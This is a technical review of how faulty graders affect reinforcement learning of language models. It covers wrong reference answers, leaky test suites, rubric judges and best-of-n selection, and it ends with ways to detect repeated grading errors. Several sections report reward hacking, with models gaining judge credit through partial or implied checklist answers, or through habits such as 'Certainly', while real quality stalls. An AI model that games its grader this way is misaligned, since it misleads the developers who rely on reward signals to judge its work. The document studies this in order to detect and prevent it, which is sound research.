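Using a perfect checker for one step in ten was enough to fix most of the runs that had stalled. The faulty checker still ended up passing nearly everything, so the model learned almost nothing from the steps it graded and learned from the perfect checker's steps instead. The collapsing runs needed the perfect checker every second step.

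### Wrong reference answers

A wrong reference answer is an especially harmful repeated error. The checker fails every correct output, so FNR is 1, and it passes every output that makes the same mistake as the reference. J for that prompt is therefore −FPR. If 40% of the model's wrong answers match the reference, J is −0.4, and training pushes the model towards the mistake each time the prompt comes up.

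Yet Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, reported large gains from training only on wrong references. Before training, they had the model answer each problem many times, took its most common answer as the label, and kept only the problems where that label was wrong. After 300 steps of GRPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which started at 49.4% on MATH-500, had improved almost as much as it did with correct labels.

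| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer, right or wrong | 27.1 |
| A wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, by Zhu and Kang, challenged the result for wrong answers. They checked 20 of the supposedly wrong labels and found that 8 were right. Some problems had several valid answers but the dataset listed only one, and the checker had missed correct answers in unfamiliar formats. They then had GPT-5 Pro list the valid answers to every problem, compared the labels with those lists using a symbolic checker and a GPT-5 judge, and removed 16.4% of the data. They inspected a final sample of 100 by hand and found no mistakes by the judge.

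The same model, trained on the remaining 12,769 problems, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than one trained on correct labels, and 10.0 and 8.5 points lower on the AIME and AMC mathematics competitions. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. When Zhu and Kang mixed wrong labels with right ones, the drop in score grew from 1.5 points with 10% of labels wrong to 9.8 with all of them wrong, and they found no safe level of wrong labels.

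Cleaning the labels therefore widened the gap from 5 points to 9, although the two studies also used different training settings. The label errors explain only part of the puzzle, because a model trained entirely on wrong answers still did slightly better on its first attempt than the untrained model. Given several attempts per problem, however, its solve rate was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's, while training on correct labels increased the number of problems solved.

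The surviving gain probably has little to do with the labels. Shao and colleagues suggest that wrong labels may work partly by rewarding the model for producing a readable answer, and partly because many of the labels are close to the truth. They also found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python in 65% of its answers, although it couldn't run the code, and that 61% of those answers were right, compared with 28% of the others. Training on any of the faulty rewards raised the share of answers with code to about 90% or more. Making the untrained model start with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to this and similar papers on related grounds, arguing that training should at least beat better prompting.

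Llama and OLMo models, which lack this habit, mostly failed to gain from the faulty rewards. Even for Qwen, the faulty rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the model. Qwen's gains may also come partly from memorised test problems. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, shown the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, could complete 54.6% of the problems, against 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

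The coin-toss result is harder to explain, since J is 0 and the expected update should also be zero. Shao and colleagues attribute it to clipping, which stops being neutral once outputs are already probable and so reinforces what the model already tends to do. Without clipping, whether gains appeared depended on the random seed. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) likewise argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the outputs are. Gupta and Joshi consider the question open. The abstract of the February 2026 revision of *Spurious Rewards* gives figures for random rewards but no longer for wrong labels, and warns that such gains may not reflect real improvements in capability.

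*When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced correct answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models kept their gains on mathematics and science with up to 70% of the labels wrong, but Llama got worse once 50% were wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems. Qwen's gains don't necessarily contradict Zhu and Kang's results, because a model can improve on its untrained version and still fall short of what correct labels would have achieved, which is what Zhu and Kang measured. More worryingly, Llama earned nearly the same training reward on mathematics however many labels were wrong, which means it was learning the wrong answers about as readily as the right ones.

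Zhu and Kang saw a similar effect. Their model's average reward during training was 149% higher on wrong labels than on correct ones, because the wrong labels were answers it already tended to give. When the model generates its own labels as it trains, this can become a feedback loop. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model that used its own majority votes as labels improved at first, then deteriorated rapidly. The labels had already been getting less accurate before it deteriorated. Leaving out the wrong labels kept training stable.

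### Human mistakes in a database task

All of those labels came from models. To test the effect of ordinary human mistakes, Zhu and Kang used BIRD, a dataset in which the model has to turn a question into a database query. They checked 600 training examples by hand and found that 372 (62%) needed correcting. They then trained five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters on the original and on the corrected examples, and tested them on questions that other people had already corrected. The models trained on the original examples were 5.7 to 12.1 points less accurate.

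This is probably the most useful number in the dispute for a developer, because it comes from real human errors and from models much larger than those in most of this literature. The error rate was unusually high, though, so a cleaner dataset would presumably lose less.

Zhu and Kang also tried to repair the damage with better algorithms. With half the mathematics labels wrong, they tested Dr.GRPO, the forward weights of Cai and colleagues, and three methods that change clipping or sampling. None improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO with correct labels. The forward weights failed even though they were computed from the true noise rates. On the database task, they left models 5.1 to 16.3 points behind those trained on correct labels, and one model did clearly worse with them than with no correction.

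Suppose half the prompts have correct references, with J = 1, and half have wrong ones, with J = −0.4. The average J is 0.3, which suggests a noisy but usable grader. Dividing the scores by 0.3 amplifies both the push towards correct answers on the first half and the push towards mistakes on the second. A better correction would require identifying which references are wrong.

### Test suites that let bugs through

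A weak test suite also makes repeated errors when it passes wrong programs, but the best evidence on these errors is more reassuring. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, fixed the main hypotheses and the analysis before running the experiment. One set of models trained on MBPP's original tests, about three per problem, and the other on MBPP+'s automatically generated tests, about 105 for each of the same problems. Everything else was the same, including the model (Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct), the 250 problems, the 400 steps of GRPO and the five random seeds.

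The models trained on the original tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On 292 problems held out from training and scored with extra tests, they did 0.20 points worse, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points better to 0.74 points worse. The inflated training score therefore came with almost no visible difference in ability.

The experiment had limited ability to detect a loss. Training with either suite improved the models by only about 2 points on average, so a loss at the edge of the interval would still be around a third of that gain. The experiment also used small models and short problems.

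About 15% of the programs that earned a reward failed the extra tests, and this share didn't grow during training. Zhang examined all 2,821 of these programs and judged 48% to be genuinely wrong (interval 36% to 61%). In most of the other cases, the extra tests or their inputs were at fault. Two other model families gave 45% and 63% genuinely wrong.

One reason the models didn't learn to exploit the weak tests is that a correct program and a wrong one that both pass get the same advantage, so training doesn't push the model from correct programs to wrong ones. Among groups with at least one passing program, only 12% to 14% had no passing program that also passed the extra tests. The untrained models already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs, so these errors weren't new. In a follow-up with 800 steps and two of the model families, the share of groups in which every passing program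 failed the extra tests still didn't grow.

The contrast with the keyword experiments suggests another reason. Adding "Certainly" works on every prompt, so training reinforces it on every prompt, whereas an incorrect program that passes three particular tests for one problem is useless for the next. If that is right, the dangerous errors are those that a single habit can exploit across many prompts, and language-model judges are more likely than test suites to make them.

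### Judges whose scores rise while quality falls

Plesner and colleagues give a small example. Besides flipping test results at random, they replaced the tests with a language model that read each program and predicted which tests it would pass. They trained Qwen3 8B on these predictions and measured its real score on held-out problems, which was 0.487 before training.

| Grader during training | Best score | Final score |
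|---|---|---|
| Real tests | 0.900 | 0.884 |
| Judge with 30 billion parameters | 0.871 | 0.869 |
| Judge with 4 billion parameters | 0.704 | 0.652 |

With the smaller judge, the real score peaked early and then fell, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges passed more than 90% of the outputs that should have passed, but the smaller one also passed more that should have failed. It did more damage than random flips of whole groups at a rate of 40%, which left a late score of 0.806.

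Plesner and colleagues did only one run per judge, and they took the judge's scores from training problems but the real scores from held-out ones. So they don't claim to know how the model gained its extra reward, or even that it exploited a specific weakness.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) come closer to showing the mechanism in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* because they applied both graders to the same answers. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, with a judge marking each answer against a checklist. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in one set of runs and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B in the other. Every 25 training steps, a panel of three stronger models from different companies marked 300 answers per subject against the same checklists.

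At each check, Mahmoud and colleagues measured the share of the judge's newly credited checklist items that all three panel members rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science, and the judge's scores climbed while the panel's levelled off. With GPT-OSS-120B, the share stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend.

In answers the model gave before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited about 10% of the medical items and 20% of the science ones. The rate is much higher among newly credited items because training reinforces whatever earns credit, and undeserved credit was often the easiest kind to get.

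The loss also appeared on HealthBench, a benchmark independent of both graders. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the model's score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The score kept improving with the stronger grader.

The 53,447 undeserved credits were of three types. In 36% of them, the item asked for several things and the judge gave credit to an answer that contained only some. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer only implied, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weaker judge made about seven times as many of these errors, but the mix hardly changed between judges or during training.

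A better judge does not fix a bad checklist. Even when GPT-OSS-120B was the judge during training, strong models that compared answers without a checklist preferred those from the untrained model. The trained model's answers had become more complete, which the checklists rewarded, but less accurate and less concise. The judge applied the checklists fairly well, but they omitted things that mattered.

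### Larger errors on worse outputs

Error can also depend on the output without repeating. A judge may score clear answers consistently and rambling answers erratically, while its errors average zero for both. This barely matters when there are few outputs, but it can ruin best-of-n selection.

Suppose half of a model's answers are good, with a true quality of 1, and half are bad, with a true quality of −1. The judge's errors are normally distributed, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for good answers and 3 for bad ones. The judge scores the good answer higher in 74% of pairs that contain one of each. The table shows how often the top-scoring answer is good.

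| Number of answers | Winner is good |
|---|---|
| 1 (random choice) | 50% |
| 2 | 62% |
| 4 | 59% |
| 8 | 42% |
| 16 | 22% |
| 64 | under 1% |

With eight answers, the developer would do better to pick one at random, because an answer needs a very high score to win and bad answers are far more likely to get one by luck. A score of 5 is eight standard deviations above what a good answer should get, but only two above what a bad one should get.

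Gui and colleagues prove more generally that if the errors are normally distributed and their spread depends on quality, the winner's quality approaches the level with the most spread-out errors as the number of outputs grows. If that level is below the average quality, selection ends up worse than random choice. In their simulations with up to 512 outputs, the winner's quality declined in four of six settings where worse outputs had larger errors. In one setting where selection failed, the scorer still ranked 83% of pairs correctly, so a test of pairwise accuracy would not have revealed the failure. When better outputs had the larger errors, the winner's quality kept improving in all six settings.

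These errors are drawn afresh each time, so averaging repeated grades helps a lot. If the judge grades each of the eight answers nine times, averaging cuts the standard deviations to a third, and the winner is good 93% of the time instead of 42%. The plain policy gradient doesn't have this problem, because such errors only make its updates noisier. A developer with an erratic judge should be most careful when picking a single winner from many outputs.

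### Errors that do no harm, or even help

Not every non-random error is harmful. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, analyse which outputs gain probability under the policy gradient and find that many errors hardly matter. If an output's score is below the model's current average, training generally won't favour it, so it matters little whether the score is slightly or far too low. Errors on outputs the model almost never produces are also mostly harmless.

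Some errors speed up learning. In the simplest version of the model, the push on an output's log-odds is its probability times its advantage, so a common output of middling quality can get a larger push than a rare excellent one. In one example, the best output has a true quality of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all the rest have −1.

Suppose the model starts by giving the mediocre output 20% of the time and the best one 1% of the time. The average score is −0.62, so their advantages are 1.42 and 1.62. The push on each output is its probability times its advantage, which is 0.28 for the mediocre output and only 0.016 for the best one, so the model shifts to the mediocre output. Once it gives that output almost every time, the average score is close to 0.8, the best output has almost no probability and a small advantage, and progress nearly stops. If the grader had mistakenly given the mediocre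 output −1, only the best output would have had a positive advantage, and the model would have moved directly toward it.

Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be made arbitrarily long by making the best output rare enough at the start. The proof covers a single prompt, a very simple model and updates without sampling noise. Real outputs also resemble one another, and they show that learning the mediocre output need not hinder learning the best one if the two are similar enough.

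Their experiment with a real language model gave Qwen3-1.7B two instructions to follow at once, each a requirement such as starting with a verb. When one instruction was much easier than the other, giving half marks for following just one could leave the model able to follow only the easy one. Rewarding the model only when it followed both taught it to follow both. When the instructions were about equally hard, either scheme usually worked. There were exceptions, including cases where only half marks worked.

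This is good evidence that partial credit can trap a model, but weaker evidence that grading errors can help. The paper treats the all-or-nothing reward as the true standard, so the partial credit is the error, and it did harm. I doubt developers would find helpful errors by accident often enough to rely on them.

The theory helps a little in choosing a reward model. Shang and colleagues trained language models with 13 different reward models and compared the results with each reward model's ranking accuracy. Ignoring mistakes that the theory classes as harmless usually improved the correlation between accuracy and results, but it stayed below 0.4, so knowing which errors a grader makes is still only a weak guide to their effect on training.

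### Signs of repeated error during training

Because these effects are hard to predict, a developer has to watch for them. The clearest sign is a training score that rises while a trusted measure doesn't. Random error with fixed rates can't produce this pattern. For a grader with an FPR of 0.1 and an FNR of 0.2, the pass rate is 0.1 + 0.7 × the share of good outputs, so it is 38% when 40% of the outputs are good. If the pass rate rises to 52%, the share of good outputs should be 60%. If the trusted measure still gives 40%, the error rates have changed, probably because the model has learned to produce something the grader overrates.

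The training score and the trusted measure should cover the same outputs, as they did for Mahmoud and colleagues. The growth of the gap between them matters more than its size, because weak tests can inflate the training score without any growing exploitation, as Zhang's did. A fall in the trusted measure doesn't prove exploitation by itself either. When Plesner and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on real test results, without a judge, its held-out score peaked at 0.658 and then dropped to 0.505.

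Mahmoud and colleagues suggest a cheaper way to detect when a model stops improving, for cases where a trusted panel is too expensive to use often. They had the model write answers with the checklist in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the same model without the checklist. The difference shrank while the model was really improving and stopped shrinking at about the point where the panel's scores peaked, a change that the training judge's scores did not reveal.

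Another sign is a concentration of errors on certain prompts or styles. If 100 false passes fell at random on 250 equally exposed prompts, only about two prompts would have three or more. In Zhang's data, 18 problems accounted for about half of the false passes. The developer can look for such problems before training starts. Zhang sampled 16 programs per problem from the untrained model and measured what share of the passing programs failed the extra tests. This share correlated at 0.80 with the problem's share of false passes during training.

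To find grading errors tied to style, the developer can sort the misgraded outputs by length, format and opening phrase, and check whether any feature becomes more common during training. The conditional advantage then gives some idea of how dangerous that feature is. A feature that usually accompanies mistakes needs attention at once, while one that usually accompanies correct work may only stall training.

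Finally, the developer can regrade outputs that the judge passed but the trusted measure has shown to be wrong. Suppose there are 50. If the judge's mistakes are random with an FPR of 0.1, only about five should pass a second time. If 40 pass again, most of the mistakes are persistent, and rewriting the judge's instructions, correcting the reference answers or adding tests would be a better use of money than further replicates.
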